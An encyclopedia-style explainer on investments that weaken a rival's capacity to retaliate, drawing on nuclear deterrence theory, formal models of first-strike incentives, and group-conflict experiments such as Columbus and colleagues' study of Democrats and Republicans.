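# Pre-emptive investment that weakens a rival's ability to retaliate in competitive races

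## What is retaliatory capacity, and how can an investment reduce it?

Retaliatory capacity is a competitor's means of hurting whoever harms it first. For a nuclear state, it is mainly the missiles and bombers that would still work after an attack. For a company, it might be the cash to fight a price war, and for a participant in a laboratory game, a key that takes money from another player. Deterrence depends on this capacity, since competitors hold back when they expect a damaging reply. A competitor that expects a clash therefore has a reason to spend beforehand on limiting its rival's ability to retaliate, which is called pre-emptive investment. It is unclear whether this makes an attack more or less likely, since a rival that cannot hit back is less of a threat but also safer to attack.

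### Three kinds of spending

A competitor preparing for a clash can invest in its own speed or strength, by hiring more engineers or building more aircraft. It can also weaken the rival's means of retaliation, by destroying them, buying up the resources they depend on or closing the routes they would take. Or it can shield itself so that retaliation does little damage. Weakening and shielding both make the rival's threat to retaliate less effective. Strengthening does not necessarily have this effect. If a state doubles its stock of missiles but all of them are too inaccurate to hit a buried silo, the other side can still retaliate with as much force as before.

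Shields reduce the damage each of a rival's weapons can do, but they are easy to overlook because they leave the weapons themselves intact. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, estimated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that five half-megaton weapons with an average aiming error of two miles might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters. With shelters that withstand 100 pounds per square inch, killing the same number would take about 60 weapons, and with deep rock shelters it might take more than a thousand.

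A single purchase can have all three effects. Suppose a small town has two bakeries, and each keeps its prices up partly because the other would respond to a price cut with its own. One of them then buys the town's only flour mill. Its own flour now costs less, which strengthens it in the ordinary way. The other bakery has to buy flour from its competitor, at whatever price the competitor sets, so it can no longer afford a long price war. If a price war happens anyway, the mill's income helps keep its owner in business. The owner may have only wanted cheaper flour, but the other baker can't tell and would be unwise to assume so.

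Economists call weakening a rival in this way "raising rivals' costs". Martínez Ordóñez, in *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage*, compares it with laying naval mines. In her model, a country considers mining a stretch of sea to keep another navy from coming to an ally's aid. The mines would endanger the country's own ships, and it would have to clear them afterwards, so it would do better without them if both sides chose at the same moment. But if the mines are in place before the other navy commits itself, that navy stays away, and the country is better off. A first mover, the side that acts or invests before the other can respond, can therefore gain without attacking.

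Golden Dome, the American missile-shield programme, is a military example of one project with three uses. President Donald Trump began it in January 2025 with an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Pentagon to plan a shield against missiles from any adversary, including "peer" powers, whereas earlier policy had aimed only at rogue states and accidental launches. He also asked for means of defeating missiles before launch, which would weaken the other side's reply, and committed the United States to guaranteeing its own ability to hit back after an attack, which would strengthen its own reply.

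Trump presented all this as defence of American citizens, but Russia and China alleged in a joint statement of May 2025 that Washington was deliberately acquiring a "first strike" capability (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). According to the text on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they also objected that the project would spur the development of weapons for destroying missiles before launch. A year later they were still complaining that the shield threatened strategic stability, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over ‘Golden Dome’ plans* (2026).

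Examining the hardware cannot settle who is right. An interceptor that might stop a surprise attack on Chicago might also stop the few missiles an enemy had left after the United States attacked first. It would probably be more effective in the second case, because there would be fewer missiles to stop. Weapons often serve both offence and defence, as Martínez Ordóñez notes, and the difference lies in the aims behind them, which are the hardest thing for a rival to see.

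### First strike and second strike

The idea of investing to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate took its modern form in the nuclear strategy of the late 1950s. Many Western commentators then believed that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to attack. Wohlstetter thought they should count the weapons that would be left after an attack instead of those that existed before it. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets, because even at ten separate sites, under extremely strong shelters, a bomber would have something like a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the Soviet attack. Deterrence depends on the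 ability to strike second, which an attacker can destroy by aiming at weapons instead of cities.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles between a peacetime force and a completed retaliation. The force has to be affordable and stable in peacetime, survive the attack, get the order to fire, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. A force that fails at any hurdle cannot retaliate, so an attacker can spend its money wherever the defender is weakest. In some cases this was cheap. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron perhaps $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one or better.

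The remedy was to bury the weapons, scatter them or keep them moving so that they could survive an attack. Wohlstetter distrusted any single fix. For example, Polaris submarines, which were to carry nuclear missiles under water, would be hard for an enemy to find, but their own commanders would also have trouble getting orders to them.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. By that test, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Larger numbers can also help. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and the defender needs 100 survivors to deter an attack. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a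 little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400, because each further halving of the defender's force takes another round of shots at all the original missile positions.

The rule has some uncomfortable implications. Schelling considered a weapon that can only kill civilians, and cannot destroy the enemy's missiles, profoundly defensive because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. An accurate missile that can hit a silo is provocative, especially if it would not survive an attack itself. He thought that the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it would not find any. He conceded that most weapons fall between the extremes, because they can survive an attack and be used to strike back, but would do more damage to the enemy's forces if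 used first.

### Pre-emption, prevention and the word "secure"

Strategists use "pre-emptive" more narrowly than politicians often do. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) calls an attack pre-emptive if the attacker strikes because it expects to be attacked soon, and preventive if it strikes because it expects to be weaker later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only clear one in a century. Preventive attacks are more common, and include Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

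The categories can overlap. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, which is a preventive motive, but they also believed that whoever attacked first would have the advantage. The danger at Osirak was in the future, but the chance to remove it would soon be gone.

Despite its name, pre-emptive investment is usually preventive in its timing, because the investor spends the money long before anyone expects an attack. It also doesn't have to be defensive, since weakening a rival's ability to retaliate can help the investor make gains. For example, RAND classifies Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as neither pre-emptive nor preventive, because Japan wanted to cripple American power in the Pacific before the United States could interfere with its conquest of Southeast Asia.

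The word "secure" can also confuse, because it refers to the attacker's safety in experiments and the defender's in nuclear strategy. In experiments, a secure strike is an attack on a side that cannot hit back. In nuclear strategy, a secure second strike is retaliatory capacity that would survive the other side's first attack. Nobody can therefore make a secure strike on a state that has a secure second strike.

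### Who pays for the reply?

States and companies are made up of people, some of whom must bear the burden of attacking or retaliating. Economists treat this as a public-goods problem. A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they contributed to it, and free-riding is taking the benefit without contributing.

Suppose four people have ten coins each. Every coin they put into a common pot doubles in value, and the four share the pot equally. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with 20. But a coin in the pot returns only half a coin to the person who gave it, so each does better by keeping their coins. If three people contribute everything and one free-rider contributes nothing, the free-rider finishes with 25 and the others with 15. If all four reason the same way, each keeps the original ten.

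The game can also include a second group of four with its own pot. Each coin put in either pot then also takes a quarter of a coin from each member of the other group. If one group puts in everything and the other nothing, the contributors finish with 20 each and the others with none. If both groups put in everything, each person gets 20 from their own group's pot and loses 10 because of the other group's contributions, so all eight finish with 10, the same as if nobody had contributed. This is an intergroup public-goods game, in which members pay individually for something that benefits their whole group and may harm another.

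The second group's retaliatory capacity is its ability to fill its pot after an attack. Members who are able to retaliate may still be unwilling, because a coin spent on hitting back costs the spender half a coin. *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict* (Rusch, 2023) reviews models that predict an extreme version of this problem. When members value a shared prize differently, only the one who values it most is predicted to fight, while the rest free-ride. Real groups get around this with punishment, payment and praise. People also fight significantly harder when they believe they are defending themselves, so an attacker who counts on free-riding among the victims may underestimate their retaliation.

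### Less fear, less deterrence

Schelling illustrates how fear can lead to violence with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. If the burglar had no gun, the householder would no longer have that reason to shoot, but if he wanted to shoot anyway, he would also have lost his main reason not to.

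In the coin example, suppose the second group would fill its pot only in response to an attack, and the first group can pay to seal that pot. If the pot stays open, an all-out attack and an all-out reply leave the attackers with ten coins each, no better off than if they had kept the peace. If the pot is sealed, the attackers have no loss to fear and can finish with 20, minus the cost of sealing. Sealing the pot therefore stops attacks by a group that acts only out of fear, but prompts a group that wants the coins to attack.

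In an experiment by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), reported in *What Makes People Go to War?*, removing the threat posed by the opposing group led to full peace. Wohlstetter argued for protecting bombers because he expected the opposite, that a force unable to strike back would invite attack.

Disarming a rival seldom removes all its weapons, and a rival that expects to lose the rest has a reason to use them early. Schelling concluded that Americans could benefit if the Soviet Union was safe from an American first strike, because Soviet leaders who feared losing their missiles to a surprise attack might launch them first.

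## When does disarming a rival pay?

An attack pays when the attacker gains more than it expects to lose through retaliation. Let G be the gain, L the damage that retaliation would do, and q the probability that the rival can still retaliate after the attack. If leaving the rival alone counts as zero, the attack is worth G − qL on average, so it pays if

G > qL

Pre-emptive investment lowers the right-hand side, because weakening the rival reduces q and shielding reduces L.

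### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first mover would gain 40 by attacking and lose 100 if the rival retaliated, and that the rival has an 80% chance of being able to retaliate. The attack has an expected value of 40 − 80 = −40, so the first mover leaves the rival alone. If it can spend 10 to cut that chance to 20%, the attack's expected value rises to 40 − 20 = 20, or 10 after subtracting the investment.

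A smaller cut in q might be worth nothing. The attack breaks even at q = 0.4, so a first mover that lowers q from 0.8 to 0.5 still can't attack profitably. Below 0.4, each further reduction of 0.1 is worth 10. The first mover should therefore spend money on lowering q only if it spends enough to get q below 0.4.

Schelling found the same kind of threshold when he asked how likely a punishment has to be before it deters. If someone gains 1 by defying a threat and getting away with it, and loses X if the punishment comes, then any probability of punishment above 1/(1 + X) is enough. He advised staying only just above that level, because a threat can fail or be carried out by accident, and the person who made it then suffers too. A rival that expects pre-emptive investment has a reason to ignore this advice. In the example, a 41% chance of retaliation would deter an attack today, but the first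 mover has to invest enough to remove the extra 39 points before an attack becomes worthwhile.

The cost of the investment affects the decision to attack only until the first mover has paid it. Suppose a government spends 15 on a shield because it fears being attacked, and the shield also cuts q to 0.3. Nobody would have bought the shield in order to attack, since the attack is worth only 10. But once the 15 is spent, a later government that wants the 40 gains 10 by attacking.

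The rival can also respond by hiding or hardening its weapons. If this brings q back up to 0.5, an attack is worth −10, so the first mover doesn't attack and has wasted its investment of 10. If r is the probability that the rival will protect itself in time, the investment is worth 20(1 − r) − 10, which is positive only if r is below one half.

The rival can also attack first. Suppose it expects to lose 60 if it waits for the attack and 50 if it strikes before the investment is complete. If it is sure the attack is coming, it strikes. If it isn't sure, and would lose nothing if the attack never came, striking is better only if the chance of being attacked is above five in six, because the loss of 50 is certain and the loss of 60 is not. Protection would usually be better, as long as it costs less than 50 and doesn't take too long.

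### Adding fear to the sum

So far a first mover that holds back gets zero, which assumes that the rival will never attack. If it might, waiting has a cost. Let D be the loss that the first mover expects from the rival's own attack, and suppose that striking first would prevent it. The condition becomes

G + D > qL

Disarming the rival reduces both the fear (D) and the deterrent (qL). An attack becomes more attractive if the deterrent falls by more than the fear does.

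If the rival in the example has a 10% chance of attacking and would do 100 worth of damage, D is 10. Complete disarmament removes 10 from the left-hand side and 80 from the right, leaving only G. The first mover then attacks if G is 40 but has no reason to if G is zero. The same measure could therefore bring peace in the laboratory game of Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk and still lead to the attack that Wohlstetter feared.

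This sum is weak because it treats D as a fixed number. The rival's chance of attacking depends on what it thinks the first mover will do, and that depends in turn on what the first mover thinks the rival will do.

### Reciprocal fear

Schelling took up this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked whether the fear that might make his householder and burglar shoot could also drive two calculating players into a war that neither wanted.

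In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that surprises the other gets h and its victim gets −h, and if both attack at once they both get 0. Since h is less than 1, each side prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack. But each has some probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, because it is irrational, somebody makes a mistake, or it likes war better than the other side thinks. Both sides know both probabilities.

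For a side facing a rival with probability P, holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Holding back is better if

P < 1 − h

Each side will tolerate up to a 50% risk that the other attacks when h is 0.5, but only 10% when h is 0.9. So weapons that make a surprise attack more rewarding can lead to war even if neither side has become more aggressive.

Schelling was surprised to find that fear did not build up gradually. If both probabilities are below the limit, both sides hold back, and each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so neither has further cause for fear. If either probability is above the limit, the side facing it attacks in self-defence, the other side foresees this, and both are certain to attack. A small risk can still add up to more than the limit over time. Suppose the sides take turns and each has a 5% chance of attacking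 irrationally at every turn. If h is 0.5, a side that must wait through 14 of the other's turns faces a total risk of 51%, so it would rather attack immediately.

A side can also gain by giving up its own ability to surprise. Suppose its rival has a 60% chance of attacking and h is 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so it attacks. The rival expects this and attacks too, and both get nothing. If the first side couldn't surprise its rival, attacking would be worth nothing to it, so it would hold back and get 0.1. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, which is the opposite of pre-emptive investment.

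Fear builds gradually when warning systems are unreliable. A radar crew might mistake bombers for seagulls and do nothing, or mistake seagulls for bombers and "retaliate" against a country that hasn't attacked. For a given budget, rules that make one error less likely make the other more likely. A state that thinks an attack has become more probable will sensibly demand less evidence before launching. That raises the chance that it attacks by mistake, so its rival demands less evidence too, and so on. The process may level off or keep escalating, depending on how quickly false alarms increase. Even if it levels off, both sides face a higher risk of war than they would have chosen together.

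An agreement to react less quickly to signs of an attack is hard to enforce, because neither side can see the rules the other uses to interpret its radar. Schelling thought the two sides might do better to change their equipment, either by visibly reducing their own ability to launch a surprise attack or by buying better warning systems.

### When toughness provokes toughness

Schelling's players fear each other, and aggression by one makes the other more aggressive. In other conflicts aggression makes the other side back down, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pre-emptive investment should work much better against an opponent who backs down. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) worked out when to expect each response.

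Two players each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can challenge the other by demanding a larger share, or do nothing. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge, they fight, because neither can withdraw its demand. Every fight reduces each player's payoff by φ, the cost of conflict, and the winner takes the whole territory. Between equals, each has an even chance of winning, but a player who challenged first and met resistance wins with probability ½ + θ, where θ is the first-mover advantage.

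The result depends heavily on two further assumptions. The players are risk-averse, so losing a piece of their own land would hurt them more than winning a piece of the same size would help them. And only each player knows how much challenging would hurt or help it through things like foreign sanctions and domestic applause, so neither can be sure what the other will do. Some players will challenge whatever happens, and others never will.

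A challenger demands the most that the other would rather give up than fight over. Let η be the share this leaves the victim, and u(x) the value of holding a share x, with the whole territory worth 1 and none of it worth 0. For two equal players, toughness provokes toughness if

½ − φ − u(η) − u(1 − η) + u(½) > 0

and provokes restraint if the left-hand side is negative. The formula compares what a player gains by challenging an opponent who is also challenging with what it gains by challenging one who isn't. If the first gain is larger, a player becomes more willing to challenge as the other becomes more threatening.

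Suppose, for illustration, that each player values half the territory at 0.75, because the first acres matter most. If a conflict costs more than 0.25, toughness always provokes restraint, as in the game of chicken, because avoiding a fight matters more than anything else. If a conflict costs only 0.1, toughness provokes toughness only when going first raises the chance of winning from 50% to above about 74%. Challenging is then the safer choice, because a player who waits for a challenge stands to lose nearly everything.

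A larger first-mover advantage also makes conflict more likely, since a challenger can demand more. If φ + θ is below one half, raising the cost of conflict at first makes war more likely, because a frightened opponent concedes more, which makes challenges more tempting. Once the opponent would concede everything, a further increase only makes both players more careful. Baliga and Sjöström think the greater temptation to challenge a frightened opponent may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars.

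In the model, one player can also invest beforehand in something that lowers its own cost of conflict, such as a defensive wall or an anti-missile system. Besides protecting the investor, this usually makes the opponent less likely to challenge. The exception arises only when each player responds to expected aggression by becoming more aggressive, and the investor fears conflict so much that it would give up the whole territory if challenged. A slightly better defense doesn't change that, so the opponent has as much to gain from a challenge as before. But it does make the investor more willing to challenge the opponent, who becomes more aggressive in response. The investor would therefore have done better to spend less.

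A missile defence large enough to greatly reduce the cost of war could move two states from a game of chicken into Schelling's situation, where each attacks out of fear. An investor who predicted the rival's reaction from its behaviour before the defence existed would then get it wrong.

The model fits land grabs better than disarming strikes. In the model, a player who doesn't challenge can always avoid a fight by conceding, but the victim of a surprise attack can't. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if players feared such attacks, one player's toughness could make the other tougher even when conflict was very costly. So their finding that a high cost of conflict produces restraint may not hold for an attack on a rival's ability to retaliate.

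### Weapons that deter and weapons that frighten

Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the superpowers from fighting, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) tried to explain both with one model in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. The 2010 journal version has the same main results.

Two groups decide in every period whether to attack or stay peaceful. While both are peaceful, each receives a benefit π per period. If peace lasts forever, this is worth π/(1 − δ) in total, where δ measures how much the groups care about the future. An attack ends the game. A group that attacks a peaceful opponent gets F, and the opponent gets S. If both attack at once, each gets W. By assumption, F > W > S, so attacking is better than being attacked while peaceful. All three payoffs are also assumed to fall when both sides acquire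 more weapons.

If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, they can keep it whenever

F ≤ π/(1 − δ)

Only the temptation to attack a peaceful opponent matters. More weapons on both sides reduce F, so they always help.

Now suppose each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Each has to consider that the other might have a lower estimate and attack, or might attack because it is worried about the first group's estimate. For equally armed groups the condition becomes

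F + (W − S) < π/(1 − δ)

The new term is what a group saves by attacking at the same time as its opponent instead of being caught unprepared. It matters even when the estimates are almost perfect. Fears did not multiply in Schelling's model, because both players knew the risks and knew that the other knew them. Here, a tiny amount of private doubt is enough to make fears multiply.

In the following invented example, permanent peace is worth 100 to each group.

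| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + (W − S) | Does peace hold when each is unsure of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 50 | 40 | 90 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 75 | 40 | 5 | 110 | No |
| Extremely destructive | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 | Yes |

With full information, peace would hold in every row. The intermediate weapons threaten peace because they do far more harm to a group caught unprepared than to its attacker. The most destructive weapons ruin everyone regardless of who starts, so there is little advantage in attacking first.

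In their more detailed version, Chassang and Padro i Miquel measure how well a group's weapons work after a surprise attack separately from how many weapons it has. If that measure falls for both groups, F rises because a victim can do less damage in return, and S falls because a victim has less chance of winning, while W stays the same. So when both sides invest in destroying each other's weapons on the ground, they have more to gain from attacking and more to fear from waiting, which makes peace harder to keep.

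When only one side gets stronger, the result can be the reverse. Each group's margin is the value of peace minus F, and unequal groups stay at peace if the product of their margins is greater than the product of their values of W − S. In the middle row of the table, each margin is 25 and each W − S is 35, so the products are 625 and 1,225 and the groups fight. If one group then arms heavily while the other keeps what it has, the strong group's F rises to 90 and the weak group's falls to 30. W − S drops to 5 for both, because it no longer makes much difference who moves first. The margins are now 10 and 70, with a product of 700, while the product of the W − S values is only 25, so peace holds.

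This works only as long as the weak group can still do some damage. If the strong group's F rises above 100, it attacks no matter how little it has to fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that when the imbalance is overwhelming, peace is possible only if the prize of war, minus the damage from the weak group's surviving weapons, is worth less than peace. This is the strike inequality, with G as the prize minus the value of the peace given up, and qL as the damage. Outbuilding a rival may therefore calm both states, but gaining the same advantage by destroying the rival's weapons also removes the threat of damage that deterred the stronger state from attacking.

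An outside peacekeeping force can reduce the fear of being attacked without disarming anyone, if the groups expect it to end any war after some delay. With full information, this expectation is harmful because it also spares the attacker a long war. It can help when each side is unsure of the other, particularly in conflicts where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. However, the model takes the stocks of weapons as given and doesn't explain why anyone bought them.

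### If the logic is right, why is pre-emption rare?

Clear cases of pre-emptive war are very rare, even though fear easily leads to war in these models. The usual explanation is that war is also damaging to the side that strikes first.

Suppose two equal states disagree over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so any division that gives both at least 30 is better than war. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 60%, each expects 40 from attacking, and only divisions that give each side between 40 and 60 are acceptable. Above 70%, each side wants more than half, so no division will satisfy both. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, in general this happens only when the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of war, which is rare. But smaller advantages still leave fewer acceptable deals, so they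 can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. The share rose from 15–18% in 1815–1900 to 30–39% after 1945. These figures combine the two kinds of attack, so they are compatible with pre-emption being rare and prevention fairly common.

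A count of wars also leaves out cases where a state saw the danger and moved its bombers, or where a threatened state gave way. And a state might stumble into a war it would never have started. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a crisis between two nuclear states in which neither values the stakes enough to launch a deliberate first strike, but the conventional forces they deploy still affect the risk of nuclear war. So the rarity of deliberate pre-emption is good evidence that leaders don't strike at the first sign of danger, but not as good evidence that weakening a rival's forces is safe.

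### Secret, slow and reversible investments

In the worked example, the rival could protect itself or strike early because it knew about the investment. If the first mover can keep the investment secret, q stays at 0.2 and the first mover attacks for a profit of 10. A side that intends to attack therefore benefits from secrecy.

A secret investment is much less useful to a side that would rather win a concession than attack. Once the investment is complete, the first mover would gain 20 by attacking and the rival would lose 60. A concession of 30 would leave both better off than an attack, provided the rival believed that conceding would prevent one. But a rival that doesn't know about the investment still thinks it has an 80% chance of retaliating, and sees no reason to concede. Telling the rival about the investment would give it the chance to respond. Schelling noticed the same difficulty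 with new weapons. A state may have to show how a weapon works to convince an enemy that it can get through the enemy's defences, which helps the enemy build better ones.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes how Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, and most historians think it would have accepted a deal. But Russia would not have believed a mere announcement of Japan's strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely, so Japan kept this information secret and went to war.

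Secrecy also hurts states that have nothing to hide. If a rival knows that hidden investments are possible, it has to guess whether a state has made one, so holding back reduces the rival's fear only if the rival can check. Announcing restraint doesn't help, since a state planning an attack would say the same. For this reason Schelling was interested in the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, which was meant to let each side see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack.

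A visible investment that takes a long time to build gives the rival time to either protect itself or strike. If protection is quick and costs less than 50, the first mover will probably have wasted its money. The investment is dangerous when it takes longer to complete than a strike takes to launch, but less time than the rival would need to hide or replace its weapons. The rival can then see that it is losing its ability to retaliate, and the only way it can use its weapons is to strike before the investment is complete.

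An investment can be reversible because the first mover can undo it or because the rival can recover from it. If the first mover can undo it, the investment can be part of a bargain, as when a navy offers to clear its mines in return for a concession. But the rival may wait for the navy to change its mind, and may doubt that the navy will keep the mines away once the rival has conceded. This commitment problem is worse when power is shifting between the two sides.

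If the rival can recover, the first mover has only a limited time to attack. Suppose q is 0.2 this year and will return to 0.5 next year. An attack is worth 20 this year and −10 next year, so a government that weakened its rival only to keep open the option of attacking must decide this year whether to attack.

The prospect of recovery can also discourage a challenge altogether. Baliga and Sjöström show that in a two-round version of their game, a player who loses territory in the first round becomes more aggressive in the second. In their numerical example, players who ignore the future each challenge with a probability of 20% in the first round, which gives a 4% chance of conflict. Players who care equally about both rounds don't challenge in the first round at all. They would probably be less willing to wait if winning the first round also made a player stronger in the second, as it would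 if the territory contained the loser's missile bases.

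## Do groups attack less when the other side cannot hit back?

Laboratory experiments are one way to estimate the numbers in the strike inequality, which determine whether disarming a rival prevents an attack or invites one. Researchers put people into groups, take away one group's ability to do harm, and measure how much the other group spends on hurting it. People became less aggressive when the other group could no longer harm them. But attacks on harmless groups didn't always stop, and were common when the attackers could profit.

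### A game where harm costs nothing extra

Many experiments on group conflict have used the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, which works like the coin game with two pots. Each payment helps the payer's group and hurts the other, so someone who pays might be hostile to the other side or generous to their own. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2024) found both motives when 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, played this game. Fans who were generous to a fellow supporter paid in more, as did fans who favoured their own side when dividing money between a supporter of each club.

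In 2008 Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv separated the desire to help one's own group from the desire to hurt the other group by adding an option. Members could now help their own group without hurting anyone, at the same cost as helping it while hurting the other group.

Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues used this game with two groups of three in *Parochial reciprocity* (2023). Each member gets 100 units to divide between keeping, helping and harming, and another 100 that they can't invest, so that nobody ends up in debt. A unit they keep is worth one unit to them. A unit they spend on helping gives half a unit to each member of their group, including themselves. A unit they spend on harming does the same, and also takes half a unit from each member of the other group.

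A member who spends all 100 units on helping therefore gets 50 back, and the other two get 50 each. As in the coin game, a member earns more by free-riding. The table shows the results when all three members make the same choice and the other group does them no harm.

| What all three members do | Each of them finishes with | Each member of the other group loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their units | 200 | 0 |
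| Help their own group | 250 | 0 |
| Help their own group and harm the other | 250 | 150 |

If both groups choose harm, all six people finish with 100, which is half of what they would have had by doing nothing.

Attackers earn nothing that they couldn't have earned peacefully. Harming the other group doesn't protect them either, because that group makes its decision without seeing theirs and has just as much to spend after an attack as before. A member who harms the other group because they expect to be harmed is therefore taking revenge in advance, without reducing the other group's ability to harm them.

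Most people who play this game leave the other group alone. Columbus and colleagues review earlier studies that found the same even between groups with a history of conflict and strong mutual dislike. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* reports no detectable difference in aggression when an attack was presented as a way to take something for one's own group.

### Removing the threat

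Böhm and colleagues studied what leads people to attack by varying how far they saw their own group as on the offensive or defensive side of a conflict. They found that the wish to protect one's group predicted retaliation and also led people to attack pre-emptively when the other group posed a potential threat.

The full peace in their experiment came after they had removed this threat completely. As Columbus and colleagues point out, the other group no longer made any decision, so it could neither do harm nor try to. Aggression may therefore have dropped because people had less to fear, or because they had nobody to be angry with.

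Columbus and colleagues wanted to vary only the other group's ability to do harm. They recruited 973 American supporters of the Democratic Party online and matched them with 96 Republicans, because supporters of the two parties tend to dislike each other. The Republicans knew that any harm they chose had a 50% chance of taking effect. Each Democrat made one decision for the case in which the Republicans' harm would take effect and another for the case in which the experimenters would cancel it. In the second case, the Republicans could still want to harm the Democrats but could not do so.

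On average, the Democrats divided their 100 units like this:

| | The Republicans' harm takes effect | The experimenters cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 43 | 45 |
| Spent on helping fellow Democrats | 34 | 38 |
| Spent on harming Republicans as well | 22.5 | 16.6 |

People spent less on harming the other side when it could not hit back, but still about three-quarters as much as when it could. Most of the money they no longer spent on harm went into peaceful help. The comparison is a good one because the same people made both decisions, half of them in each order, and Columbus and colleagues had registered the prediction in advance.

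Participants also guessed how members of each party would spend their money, with a better chance of a bonus for accurate guesses. When the threat was real, Democrats who expected Republicans to spend about 8 units on harm spent an estimated 20 units on it themselves, and those who expected about 43 spent 25. When the experimenters cancelled the Republicans' harm, the same difference in expectations raised spending only from 15.7 to 17.5, which could easily be chance. So people acted on their suspicions mainly when the suspected attack could hurt them. Even then, expecting 35 more units of harm raised their own spending by only about five. The difference between the two situations was only just statistically significant.

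Columbus and colleagues call this pattern parochial reciprocity: people retaliate against harm to their own group, including harm that hasn't happened yet. They contrast it with parochial altruism, an evolutionary theory in which people are disposed to make sacrifices for their own group and to hurt other groups. On that theory, the most devoted Democrats should have been the most aggressive, but they weren't. People who cared more about fellow Democrats also tended to care more about Republicans. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reached a similar conclusion using a game in which players can press a button to attack first. Fear led players to attack, and spite did not.

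Weisel and Zultan agree that threats mobilise people, but say their data rule out reciprocity as the reason. In their experiments, people contributed more to a conflict when they saw the threat as aimed at their group, and less when they saw it as aimed at themselves. Weisel and Zultan attribute the increase to identification with the group. The reason matters to anyone who hopes to calm a rival by disarming. If people reciprocate, the rival has to believe that it won't be attacked. If they respond because they see a danger to their group, it may also matter whether leaders describe the danger as one to the nation or to particular people.

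### Why some of the harm remained

Columbus and colleagues suggest that harm persisted in their experiment because the Republicans still made a decision, and a failed attack can make people nearly as angry as a successful one. But when attacks couldn't succeed, Democrats who expected more of them were barely harsher than those who expected fewer, so anger at failed attacks probably wasn't the main reason.

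Participants' expectations of their own side were a much better predictor. Democrats who thought other Democrats would spend about 33 units on harm spent around 27 themselves, and those who expected about 7 spent around 13. This link was about as strong without a threat as with one. People may have wanted to fit in, or to do their share of what they saw as a joint effort. Columbus and colleagues add that participants may have expected approval for being tough. The influence may also have run the other way, if people who had already decided to attack assumed that others would do the same.

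In either case, disarming the Republicans did not change what Democrats expected of each other. A group used to treating a rival as an enemy could keep doing so for a while after the rival becomes harmless, because each member is guided by what the others do.

Dislike also contributed. Democrats who cared little about Republicans' welfare spent about 22 units on harm, compared with about 17 for those who cared a lot, and the threat made no real difference to this gap. But strong hostility was rare in the football fans' study and the four others that Böhm and Glowacki published with it. The researchers classified people by how they treated a fellow group member compared with themselves, and an outsider compared with a fellow group member. Four types made up about 94% of more than 2,000 measurements, and people of these types were either impartial between the groups or only mildly biased towards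 their own.

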